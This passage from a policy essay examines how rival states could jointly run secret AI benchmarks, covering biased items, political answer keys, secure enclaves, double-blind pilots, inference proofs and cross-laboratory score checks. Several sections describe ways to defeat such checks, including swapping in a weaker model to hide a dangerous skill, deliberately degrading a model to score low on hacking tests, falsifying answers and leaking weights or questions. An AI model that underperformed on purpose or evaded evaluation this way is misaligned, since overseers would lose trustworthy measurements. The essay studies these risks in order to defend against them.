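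A shift doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Perhaps state A's engineers wrote longer documents and its model handles long documents better. The parties should compare items on the same subject, in the same format and of similar length. If the shift disappears, they have found a real difference in ability and only need to agree on the mix of items. If it remains, they can look at the items' sources and original language. Items from a third country would help show whether A's set, B's set or both are unusual.

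PISA has found such patterns, including in 2018, when students in Viet Nam did unexpectedly well on multiple-choice questions compared with written ones. The OECD found no evidence of data manipulation and considered coaching on PISA-like questions the most plausible explanation. It decided that it could not validly place Viet Nam's results on the common scale. A developer can similarly train a model on questions that resemble the test.

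Evidence from schools suggests that honest experts are bad at choosing items that help their own side. Adams, Berezner and Jakubowski (2010), in *Analysis of PISA 2006 Preferred Items Ranking Using the Percent-Correct Method*, re-ranked countries using the science items each had most wanted to include, plus the 22 older items. Macao rose from 18th to 11th on its own choices, but the Slovak Republic fell from 31st to 35th, and countries did not generally gain. When the ranking left out the older items, Sweden dropped from 21st to 30th, although it had given its top rating to just five new items. The researchers concluded that the pool of items must be large and draw on many countries' views.

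This is less reassuring for AI, because the school experts were not trying to win and couldn't give each question to thousands of their pupils before voting on it. An AI institute can run its own country's models and a rival's on 5,000 draft questions overnight, then submit the 500 on which its own country's models did better. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with any single item. The best defence is to seal the items before developers finish the models that will take the test. Item writers could then try their drafts only on older models, and any advantage they gained would probably shrink with each new generation.

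Finding individual biased items is also harder with models than with pupils. PISA has thousands of test-takers in many countries, whereas the parties might have 15 suitable models from each side. If 10 of the 15 Chinese models solve an item and 6 of the 15 American ones do, the gap is 27 points, but its standard error is about 18, so it could be due to chance. Repeating the test on the same models gives a better estimate for each model but doesn't increase the number of models. The parties can detect bias in a group of items much more reliably than in a single item.

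When a PISA item is unusually hard or easy in one country, the OECD normally estimates a separate difficulty for that country and stops using the item to compare the country with others. In 58 of 79 participating countries and economies, over 85% of the reading items kept the common difficulty estimates. A benchmark could use the same method, but setting aside every item on which the two countries' models differ may remove a real difference in ability. The parties should require a second reason, such as a translation error, before they exclude an item.

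### Political content

Some items favour one side because the answer key is political. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers report scores on C-Eval and CMMLU, two benchmarks that take many questions from Chinese exams. Their creators had good reason to build them, since English-language benchmarks tend to reflect the countries that produce them. C-Eval and CMMLU cover subjects such as literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules, but China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, also found sections on Communist Party ideology and questions whose answers follow Beijing's position on Taiwan and Hong Kong.

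Designers can fix some of these questions by changing the subject. One question, from a mock civil service exam, presents the argument that Taiwanese people are not Chinese because everyone under the jurisdiction of the People's Republic is Chinese and the Taiwanese are not under its jurisdiction. The model has to find an argument with the same logical flaw. The reasoning is flawed whatever one thinks of Taiwan, and designers could test the same flaw just as well with the argument that all bakers get up early, Anna isn't a baker, and therefore Anna doesn't get up early.

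Another question is about the only source of Hong Kong's high degree of autonomy, and the expected answer is authorisation by the central government. No change of subject would make the question neutral. The designers could instead ask the model to state the Chinese government's position, which both sides can verify without agreeing with it. China Media Project notes that ChatGPT beat a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI on C-Eval's ideology sections, so a high score there evidently shows knowledge of the official answer rather than loyalty to it.

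CAISI's count of misleading Communist Party narratives depends just as much on one government's answer key, even if some of its judgements are correct.

The case for testing political answers anyway is that censorship matters to users. A Kenyan ministry choosing a model for schools may care more about whether the model answers history questions honestly than about its mathematics score. If the shared benchmark leaves out political questions, a heavily censored model could get an excellent result, and a government could advertise it as internationally approved.

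One possible compromise is to measure consistency. Evaluators could ask a model the same factual questions in Chinese and English and count how often it answers in one language but refuses in the other. Rival states could use this test without agreeing about Taiwan. However, it would miss a model that gives the same false answer in both languages, and the choice of questions would still be political.

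The two powers should leave disputed political content out of the common score, at least at first, and say so next to every result. Each government, and anyone else, can run a separate political test and publish its questions and answer key. Importing countries could then compare the same model's results on American, Chinese and perhaps Indian tests.

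## Running a secret test on a secret model

With an open-weight model such as V4, the evaluator can keep the 800 sealed items on its own machines. With a closed model, the evaluator won't show the developer the items, and the developer won't hand over the weights. Some computer still has to run the model on the items to produce a score, and somebody has to own, program and guard that computer.

### Where the questions can meet the model

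The simplest arrangement is to test through **the developer's online interface**, which protects the weights but reveals the questions to the developer. The evaluator also can't tell which model or settings produced the answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists substitutions that save a provider money without customers seeing them, such as a smaller model at busy times, less precise arithmetic or a smaller reasoning budget. In a test between states, a developer might also substitute a weaker model to hide a dangerous skill.

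**Handing over the weights** to the evaluator puts the model at risk instead of the test. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model so that a benchmark could stay secret. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, so a thief could steal it on a pocket-sized drive.

The evaluator's team can also take the questions to **the developer's premises** and watch the run there. The weights never leave the building, and the team can insist on unplugging the machine from the network. But the developer supplied the machine and could have hidden a recorder in it. To protect the questions, the team would want to take the disks away or destroy them afterwards, but the developer would worry that a disk taken away holds traces of the weights.

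The last option is a **secure enclave**, part of a chip that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Both sides send their secrets into the enclave, and only an agreed result comes out.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator takes on trust | What the developer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | The developer won't keep the questions and runs the stated model | Very little |
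| Weights handed over | The files contain the stated model | The evaluator won't copy, lose or misuse the weights |
| Developer's premises | The machine doesn't record questions or fake answers | The visitors won't smuggle anything out |
| Secure enclave | The chipmaker and the host won't collude, and the software has no holes | The same |

*TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, also considers a trusted third party that receives the model and the questions unencrypted. This is technically easy, but an organization that held unencrypted American and Chinese weights would be an extremely attractive target for spies.

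### How an enclave works

An enclave has to convince two parties, who may be thousands of kilometres away, that a particular machine is running a particular program. Trask and colleagues describe the process, which has six main steps:

1. **The chip gets a key.** The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
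2. **The chip encrypts its memory.** It creates a temporary key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who inspects the memory in between should find only scrambled data.
3. **The machine measures its software.** Each layer computes a hash of the next one before starting it, from the firmware up to the test program. A changed program would have a different hash.
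4. **Outsiders rebuild the software.** A hash is of little use to someone who doesn't know which program it belongs to. Engineers therefore publish the source code with a build procedure that always produces exactly the same file. A single honest person who rebuilds it and gets a different hash can expose a substitution.
5. **The chip signs a report.** This is the attestation. It contains the hashes, a random number that the checking party has just supplied, and a new public key. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report, and data encrypted with the new key can be read only inside this enclave.
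6. **Both sides check, then send.** The evaluator and the developer each compare the report with the hashes they expect. If everything matches, they upload the encrypted questions and weights, and the program runs once both have approved it.

The enclave guarantees only that the agreed software is running, so a security flaw in that software defeats the scheme. If the operating system allowed remote login, for example, an administrator could change the test after both sides had checked it.

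The two sides may also want to hide parts of their code from each other. Trask and colleagues let them black out these parts, but the hidden code may call only functions from an approved list. The list includes functions for adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not for opening a network connection. The evaluator can then be fairly confident, without reading the developer's hidden code, that it won't send the questions anywhere.

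Nobody outside the chipmaker can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's internal microcode. Every customer gets the same microcode, so a cloud company can't alter it for one customer. That doesn't help a customer who suspects the chipmaker.

An attestation can also make the result checkable. In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, test program and questions, and the parties publish the statement in a public log. When the developer later offers the model from another enclave, users can check that it is the model that earned the score.

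The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters in an enclave on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a less compressed version on a graphics chip (GPU) without an enclave. If 800 questions needed 500 tokens each, the enclave would take about 60 hours and the GPU about 33 minutes. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the GPU version scored 58.9%. Compression and a shorter context explain most of that difference, since the compressed model did about as badly outside the enclave. A developer who has to compress a model or shorten its context to fit it in an enclave could therefore get a lower score without anyone cheating.

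Newer GPUs have enclaves of their own, with a reported slowdown of less than 5%.

### The first double-blind tests

In 2024 the UK institute and Anthropic tested a GPU enclave with nothing secret in it. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used the old public model GPT-2 as a stand-in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset as a stand-in for the government's questions. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only code both sides had approved. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

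Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on August 27, 2026, in a post by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. "Double-blind" means that the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller closed models. Five parties divided the work:

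- **Google DeepMind** supplied the weights and the software that runs the model.
- **MLCommons** supplied reserve questions from its AILuminate benchmark that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.
- **AVERI**, a non-profit research institute that works on AI auditing, held the keys to the questions and answers and judged the answers.
- **Google Cloud** supplied the machine, which combined an Intel processor with a single Nvidia H100 GPU. Both chips have enclaves.
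- **OpenMined**, a non-profit that develops privacy software, provided PySyft, the program through which the others submitted and approved code.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own private questions about content that is harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google couldn't see the questions or answers.

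The pilot shows that a leading developer's lawyers and security staff will allow a real model and someone else's real questions onto the same machine. It is weaker evidence that such a test measures the model accurately, because Trask and colleagues' technical report gives no scores and doesn't compare the enclave run with an ordinary one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether using the enclave affected the answers.

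The technical report is frank about several gaps in the security:

- **Uninspected code.** Google would have had to rewrite its software to use only open-source components, which was too much work for the pilot. Some proprietary code therefore ran without inspection or an approved list of functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- **Builds that outsiders can't reproduce.** The source code of the enclave's operating system is open, but Google's builds include private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file.
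- **Google's role in checking.** Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.
- **Size.** One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for fewer than 80 billion parameters at one byte each. The largest models need many GPUs in several machines, and the team has yet to extend the method to them.

Because of the first three gaps, the evaluator has to trust Google, which was both the developer of the model being tested and the host, since it owned the machine. That arrangement was reasonable for a first trial among partners, and Trask and colleagues plan to fix the software problems. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's data.

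### When the host may be an adversary

Even with perfect software, rival states would face the harder problem of trusting the companies behind the hardware. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave is safe if its users believe the cloud company and the chipmaker are unlikely to collude against them. AVERI could assume that Intel and Nvidia had little to gain from helping Google cheat on a safety test. But a Chinese evaluator would notice that Google, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies, and that the US government could pressure all three. An American developer would have the same worry about a Huawei chip in an Alibaba data centre.

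Physical possession of the server is a danger even if the chipmaker is honest. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) found in *TEE.fail* that someone who holds a server can cheaply defeat current Intel and AMD enclaves, and the manufacturers consider such attacks out of scope. A government that hosts the machine has the means to do this, so attestation alone can't protect its rival.

One partial remedy is to repeat the test in enclaves from different manufacturers. *Attestable Audits* points out that each party can then choose which attestation to believe, but that a single compromised enclave is enough to leak the model or the questions. Suppose each of two enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that both produce a false result is 0.05², or 0.25%, compared with 5% for a single enclave. But the chance that at least one leaks rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95², or about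 9.8%.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for parties that barely trust each other. It combines repeated computation with physical measures, including disconnecting the machines from all networks, monitoring them and wiping their memory. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s.

### How to inspect a warhead without seeing it

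A state that promises to dismantle nuclear warheads may have to show inspectors that the object in a container is a real warhead. A radiation detector can help confirm this, but detailed measurements can also reveal the warhead's design, which the state wants to keep secret. Neither side trusts a measuring device that the other has built alone.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to let the agency's inspectors check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning anything classified. Their main tool was an information barrier, a shielded enclosure around the detector and its computer. The computer checks whether plutonium is present, whether its mix of isotopes is typical of weapons and whether its mass exceeds an agreed minimum. It then shows a green or red light for each check, so the inspectors never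 see the measurements. The three parties largely solved the technical problem, but the two governments never put the system into use.

The UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, brought together a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway acquire such weapons, so British experts couldn't show the Norwegians a real design. The two countries **built an information barrier together** from simple parts that both could examine. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with the Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and the British playing the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt replaced plutonium.

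Joint construction doesn't settle who guards the device before the inspection, or who keeps it afterwards. The host won't let a device that has measured a real warhead leave, so the inspectors can't take it apart to look for tampering. They can get around this with **duplicates**. Suppose the parties build ten identical devices and store them at the host's site. On the day, the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and four others to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged one device, the chance that the inspectors use it is 10%. If it has rigged two, it succeeds only if the inspectors use one and don't dismantle the other:

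2/10 × 5/9 ≈ 0.11.

Rigging more than two devices lowers the host's chances, so 11% is the best it can do. If there are 30 devices and the inspectors dismantle 14, its best chance falls to about 3%.

### A guarded room for AI tests

The same three ideas suggest a way to test a closed model. The neutral host provides a shielded room without a network connection. The parties buy several identical servers from ordinary stock, choose one at random for the test, and each take apart some of the others. Engineers from both countries install the software together. The developer brings the encrypted weights and the test designers bring the encrypted questions, and neither enters a decryption key until both have checked the machine. After the run, the parties destroy the server's memory and disks in front of each other.

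Only the score leaves the room, and it carries very little information. A test with 800 questions has 801 possible scores, so each run reveals at most log₂ 801, or about 9.6 bits. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 256 billion bits at eight bits each. A malicious test program would need more than 26 billion runs to leak them all by manipulating the score. It could leak far more if every answer left the room in full.

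This limit makes auditing harder. For models already on the market, the operators could send the records of each run to both capitals. Here the records contain the secret questions, so they have to stay in the room, and the auditor has to work there too. The operators can publish a hash of the records so that nobody can alter them unnoticed before the auditor arrives. If people need to judge the answers, as AVERI did, they also have to sit in the room, and the host must make sure they don't take notes out.

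The nuclear precedent is least helpful with hardware. Researchers at Princeton built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II home computer. The processor's designers couldn't have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later, and its roughly 3,500 transistors are few enough to check, whereas an H100 AI chip has 80 billion. Choosing servers at random from a set of duplicates can expose a host that has altered some of them, but not a weakness that the manufacturer has built into all of them.

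A chip with a hidden back door can't do much harm if the parties keep it in a room without a network and destroy it after the test, but it could still falsify the score. Repeating the test on a Chinese chip would help to detect a false score. Leaks would be less of a concern because both machines would be in the guarded room.

If the test questions leaked, later models might do suspiciously well on them compared with new questions, whereas the theft of a model's weights might never be discovered. The designers can also replace leaked questions, but the developer can't make stolen weights secret again. A developer therefore has good reason to prefer a method that never lets the weights leave its building, even if that exposes some of the questions.

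### Proving which model answered

The guarded room also can't show that the developer brought the model it sells. A **commitment** helps with this because the developer publishes a hash of the weights before the test and then can't switch to another model unnoticed. Song's proposed commitment also covers hidden instructions, number formats and the rule for choosing words, which can change the answers too.

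Someone needs the weights to check a plain hash. A **zero-knowledge proof** avoids this by convincing the checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that the committed model gave a particular answer to a particular question.

Warhead inspection offers a physical example. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed checking a warhead by comparing it with one known to be genuine. The host secretly preloads two sets of detectors with the opposite of the pattern that a genuine warhead produces. Behind a genuine warhead, the pattern and its opposite add up to a blank image, which reveals nothing about the design. A fake spoils the image unless the host has preloaded one set to match the fake. But the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which warhead, so half the time the doctored set goes behind the genuine one and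 exposes the fraud. After five rounds, a cheating host has a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected.

Random choices also make it possible to check a model's arithmetic cheaply. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer says that A times B equals C, and each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r, which the developer couldn't have predicted, and test whether

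A(Br) = Cr.

This takes about 50 million multiplications (3 × 4,096²). If any entry in C is wrong, the check will almost certainly fail for a random r. Zero-knowledge proofs use more elaborate random checks and mask the numbers, so the checker never sees the matrices.

These proofs suit rivals well because they don't depend on an honest chipmaker or host, but they demand a lot of computation from the developer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Among the systems that report a comparison, proving takes roughly 10 to 1,000 times as long as running the model.

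The technology has improved quickly. The table shows four systems, with figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

| System | Largest model in a full proof | Proving speed | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per proof | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |
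| FlashProve-Next (2026) | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds per response | By design, but the security proof is incomplete |

For short questions, cost is no longer a serious obstacle. If each of 800 questions took 4,096 tokens, Sable would need about 21 hours on one GPU and cost about $51. But Sable doesn't hide the weights completely. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them, which is fewer than 24 tests at 800 proofs each. Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models, where the weights don't need to stay secret.

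FlashProve hides the weights. At its reported speed, 800 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two hours on one H100. But by default, each proof covers only one token of the answer. An optional setting checks every token, but less strictly. FlashProve also handles sequences of only 1,024 tokens, which is too short for most hard reasoning problems.

The proof systems can't yet handle long tasks. Sable's longest proof covered 16,384 tokens, while AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for one attempt at a short hacking task. At the published speeds, proving an attempt of that length would take between about 6 hours and 26 days, even if the systems could handle it. A proof of the model's arithmetic also wouldn't show that the simulated network the model attacked had worked properly.

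Another problem is that most of these systems prove results for a converted copy of the model rather than the model the developer runs. Ordinary GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, so developers of proof systems first convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic. Solberg found that the converted version of one model predicted the same next token as the original only 86% of the time. Two other converted models still scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But a difference of that size could be as large as the gap between two countries' models, and a developer who wanted a low score on a hacking test would have a reason to convert its model badly. The parties should therefore test the converted version against the original on public questions first.

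Song avoids the conversion by checking random samples of the original calculation. By default, this catches a developer only if at least half of the calculation is wrong. Each sample then has at most a 50% chance of missing the fraud, so the probability that all 105 samples miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The probability has to be this small because a cheating developer could keep trying until it got a lucky set of samples. But a developer who falsified 49% of the calculation every time would stay below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 6.6 times as many samples.

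*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking only a random path through the network. The developer's part takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the guarantee is weaker, and each check reveals the weights along the path.

### Commit first, then reveal the questions

None of these proofs hides the questions from the developer, who has to read them to run the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to a benchmark certificate. It proves that a model with hidden weights and up to 13 billion parameters earns a stated score on a given set of texts, but those texts are public.

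The parties can work around this by fixing the model before they reveal the questions. They plan to retire 200 of the 800 items each year anyway, so they can use those items for a final test:

1. Every developer publishes a commitment to its model, instructions and settings by the same date.
2. The two governments draw the 200 items by lot and jointly choose the random numbers that determine the model's choice of words. Otherwise a developer could rerun each question until it got a good answer.
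3. The developers receive the items, run them on their own machines and return the answers within a few hours.
4. The parties check that the committed models produced the answers, then publish the items.

Developers see these items only after committing to a model, so they cannot train that model on them. With 200 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the test can detect only large differences between models. The test would also run only once a year unless the designers wrote more items.

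Where proofs are still too slow or too restrictive, inspectors can do the check in step 4. They bring a server chosen at random from a common stock to the developer's premises, load the committed weights, confirm the hash and rerun some of the questions. If the developer has falsified 20 of the 200 answers, rerunning 20 at random has about an 11% chance of missing all of them, and rerunning 40 has about a 1% chance. The questions are no longer secret by then, so the server can stay with the developer, which removes the dispute over who keeps the hardware.

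This method is a good starting point for tests on mathematics, languages or technical documents. It doesn't work for questions that are dangerous in themselves, such as those that describe a step in making a biological weapon, because the developers would read them and nobody could safely publish them. For those, rivals would need to use the guarded room or keep testing separately.

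## Checking that laboratories in different countries get the same result

A proof or an inspector can confirm that a committed model produced certain answers, but another laboratory might report a different score for the same model because it uses a different harness. If an American laboratory reports 62% and a Chinese one 54%, the two governments need to know whether their laboratories measure the same way before they argue about the model. They can find out through an interlaboratory comparison, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results.

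### Three exercises among friendly governments

The Network has run three joint testing exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
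| Who ran the tests | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran one language each | Singapore (leaks and fraud); United Kingdom, European Union and Australia (hacking) |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four main models, all anonymous |
| Tasks | School arithmetic, reading comprehension, exam questions in 14 languages | About 700 prompts testing safeguards, in up to ten languages | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |

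In the second and third exercises, the members mostly divided the work. Singapore ran the language tests, and its partners translated the tasks and graded the answers in languages they knew. In the hacking tests, the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the models, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Each of the three varied different settings, and other members analysed the transcripts. Dividing the work saves allies a lot of duplicated effort, but it leaves the first exercise as the clearest comparison between laboratories.

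The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not include the United States, though the hacking tests used software that CAISI had written.

Singapore and South Korea later ran their own smaller exercise. They agreed on the main features of an AI agent and tested whether it leaked sensitive data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026). The whole Network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise.

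### What moved the scores

**Software that reads the answers** caused the most instructive error. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, all three institutes gave Llama eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. But Llama scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the United Kingdom's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams compared their code and transcripts, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes traced the gap to how the software extracted the answers and how long it let the model reason. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%, which means about 83 more answers were marked correct out of 1,319 test questions.

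Prompts made an even bigger difference in reading comprehension, where the teams varied them on purpose. The British team gave no worked examples and scored 73.3. Singapore gave four and scored 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent longer refining detailed instructions and scored 82.7. The teams were all testing the same model, yet the 9.4-point gap between the American and British scores is larger than the average gap between DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6 in CAISI's tests.

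Part of such a gap can come from the scoring rule. This benchmark uses the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the model's words that are in the expected answer) with recall R (the share of the expected words that the model gave):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the answer in the key is "March 1911" and the model answers "in early March 1911", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible would raise its score without improving its reading comprehension.

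Translation can change what an item tests, and so can differences in law. In the second exercise, one prompt asked the model to forge handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds harmless. Another prompt asked the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish. The translator had changed "Hello" to the Malay "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" isn't an English word. Canadian graders pointed out that a question about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't test respect for copyright in Canada, where the poem's copyright has expired.

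A bad translation can make an AI agent appear to behave well. In the third exercise, one model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian team suspected the model was simply worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, partly because many of the translated tools failed. The team expects the model to become less safe in Farsi as it gets more capable.

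**Grading by another model** shifted some scores by about 10 points. In the second exercise, Japanese graders read 400 answers from one model and found 81 unacceptable. The judge model flagged only 41 of those and none of the others, so it rated about 90% of the answers acceptable, compared with the humans' 80%. A typical mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. Judges did worse when grading agents. In the third exercise, one judge disagreed with human graders on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Both judges were too lenient in most languages but stricter than the humans in Mandarin. In a shared benchmark, that could make a model look safer in English than in Mandarin.

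Human graders disagree as well. When two graders assessed similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, the English grader thought the answer was too vague to be useful, while the French grader considered it a set of instructions. In the third exercise, the Canadian team put one model's pass rate in English at 57.1%, and the French team put it at 60%. Perhaps one team left out tasks that nobody could assess. A model that passes 89 of 156 tasks has a pass rate of 57.1%, or 60.1% if eight unclear tasks don't count.

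**Randomness settings** affected the two models in the hacking tests differently. Temperature is a number that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Both models ran at the same temperatures, but Model E could choose from its whole vocabulary and Model F only from its 64 most likely words. Model E did noticeably worse at high temperatures, while Model F barely changed. Seah and colleagues report this in their detailed analysis, but in their closing list of findings they attribute the decline to Model F, as does UK AISI in its summary. Someone seems to have swapped the labels, and a government that relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

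Faulty tasks also lowered scores. The instructions for one hacking task said to open encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py. This error caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a technical fault in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's on the same benchmark. Seah and colleagues note that the models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the faults probably made them look less capable than they were.

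Doubling the token budget from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, and making more than five attempts at each task hardly reduced the uncertainty. This suggests that laboratories needn't match every setting exactly. But the models solved only about a tenth of the tasks on the harder benchmark, and a stronger model might make better use of a larger budget.

### What the Network has agreed

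Members discussed these lessons in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points of agreement:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before running it.
- Report the methods so that others can, in principle, repeat the work.
- Choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its ordinary performance.
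- Check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- Give uncertainty estimates and make the test conditions realistic.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

China could probably accept all eight, partly because they are general. Members hadn't agreed on how much information evaluators should share or how flexible a common report template should be. Both questions would matter a great deal between rival states. Members also left open what to prioritise, how to test whole AI systems, and whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm.

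*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators who compare models always use the same scoring criteria and graders. They may vary the prompts if they want to see the best that each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. This rule is useful for rival states, which could agree on one answer key and still let each laboratory look for the best prompts.

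Evaluators should also keep complete logs, including those of any judge model, and record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick the most likely word, its answers can vary because of how the provider groups requests. The document recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they get access to the model. To check that a model is working properly, evaluators should compare a few results with published scores and investigate "substantial discrepancies". The document doesn't define "substantial".

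It also covers only tests that software can grade automatically. It leaves out agents, safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it does not cover a test of whether agents obey an order to stop. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### How measurement institutes compare results

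Most countries have a national metrology institute, which maintains measurement standards for quantities such as mass, length and time. If two institutes disagreed about the kilogram, a buyer couldn't rely on scales calibrated in the seller's country. To prevent such problems, the institutes of 38 countries signed a mutual recognition arrangement in 1999, and about 100 countries and economies now take part. The members include NIST in the United States and China's National Institute of Metrology, so the two governments' laboratories already compare measurements and publish the differences.

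In a typical comparison, a steel weight travels from one institute to the next. Each institute measures it and reports a value with an uncertainty. The coordinating institute then calculates a reference value from the results. The institutes don't have to match it exactly, but an open database shows how far each one was from it.

Laboratories often express a deviation as a single number:

E_n = (x_lab − x_ref) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²).

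Here x_lab is the laboratory's result and x_ref is the reference value. Each U is an expanded uncertainty, a margin wide enough to contain the true value about 95% of the time. If E_n is above 1 or below −1, the laboratory's result differs from the reference value by more than the two uncertainties can reasonably explain.

Suppose a laboratory reports that a model solves 62% of a set of tasks, give or take 3 points, and the reference value is 54%, give or take 4. Then

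E_n = (62 − 54) / √(3² + 4²) = 8 / 5 = 1.6,

so the laboratory and the reference disagree. If the laboratory had claimed an uncertainty of 8 points instead of 3, E_n would be about 0.9 and it would pass. A careless laboratory can therefore get a good E_n by admitting to a huge uncertainty. The parties should publish the uncertainties next to the deviations and set a maximum.

They also have to decide **which uncertainty to use**. In the first joint exercise, for example, the institutes reported GSM8K scores of 94.8 ± 0.6 and 96.4 ± 0.5. These margins match one standard error for a sample of 1,319 questions, so the expanded uncertainties are about twice as large. With these uncertainties and the American result as the reference, E_n is −3.3 for Singapore's original score, −0.1 for its corrected score and almost exactly −1 for the British score.

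But these margins mostly show how much the score might change with different questions. All three institutes used the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain why the model got about 21 fewer right in the British test. A fair comparison should include only the uncertainty from what can vary between repeated runs of the same test, such as the randomness in the model's answers. That uncertainty is smaller, so the British result might well count as a disagreement.

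When metrologists compare institutes' measurements and one result looks odd, the coordinator may ask the institute to check its arithmetic but doesn't reveal whether the result is too high or too low, or by how much. If the institute finds no error, the result stands. The Network's members instead debugged their code together after seeing one another's scores. That suited an exercise meant to find problems, but between rivals it would let a laboratory keep looking for errors until its score matched everyone else's, and the final agreement would mean very little. Rival laboratories should publish their original scores as well as any corrections.

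The comparison with metrology is weakest for the quantity being measured. A steel weight has a mass whether or not anyone weighs it, but a model's score depends on the prompt and the budget, so "54%" has a definite meaning only together with a written procedure.

### Planted samples

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has to rely on laboratories in countries that distrust one another. Its inspectors may collect soil or water to be tested for traces of a nerve agent, and a wrong analysis could lead to a false accusation. The OPCW therefore allows laboratories to analyse inspection samples only if they regularly pass proficiency tests.

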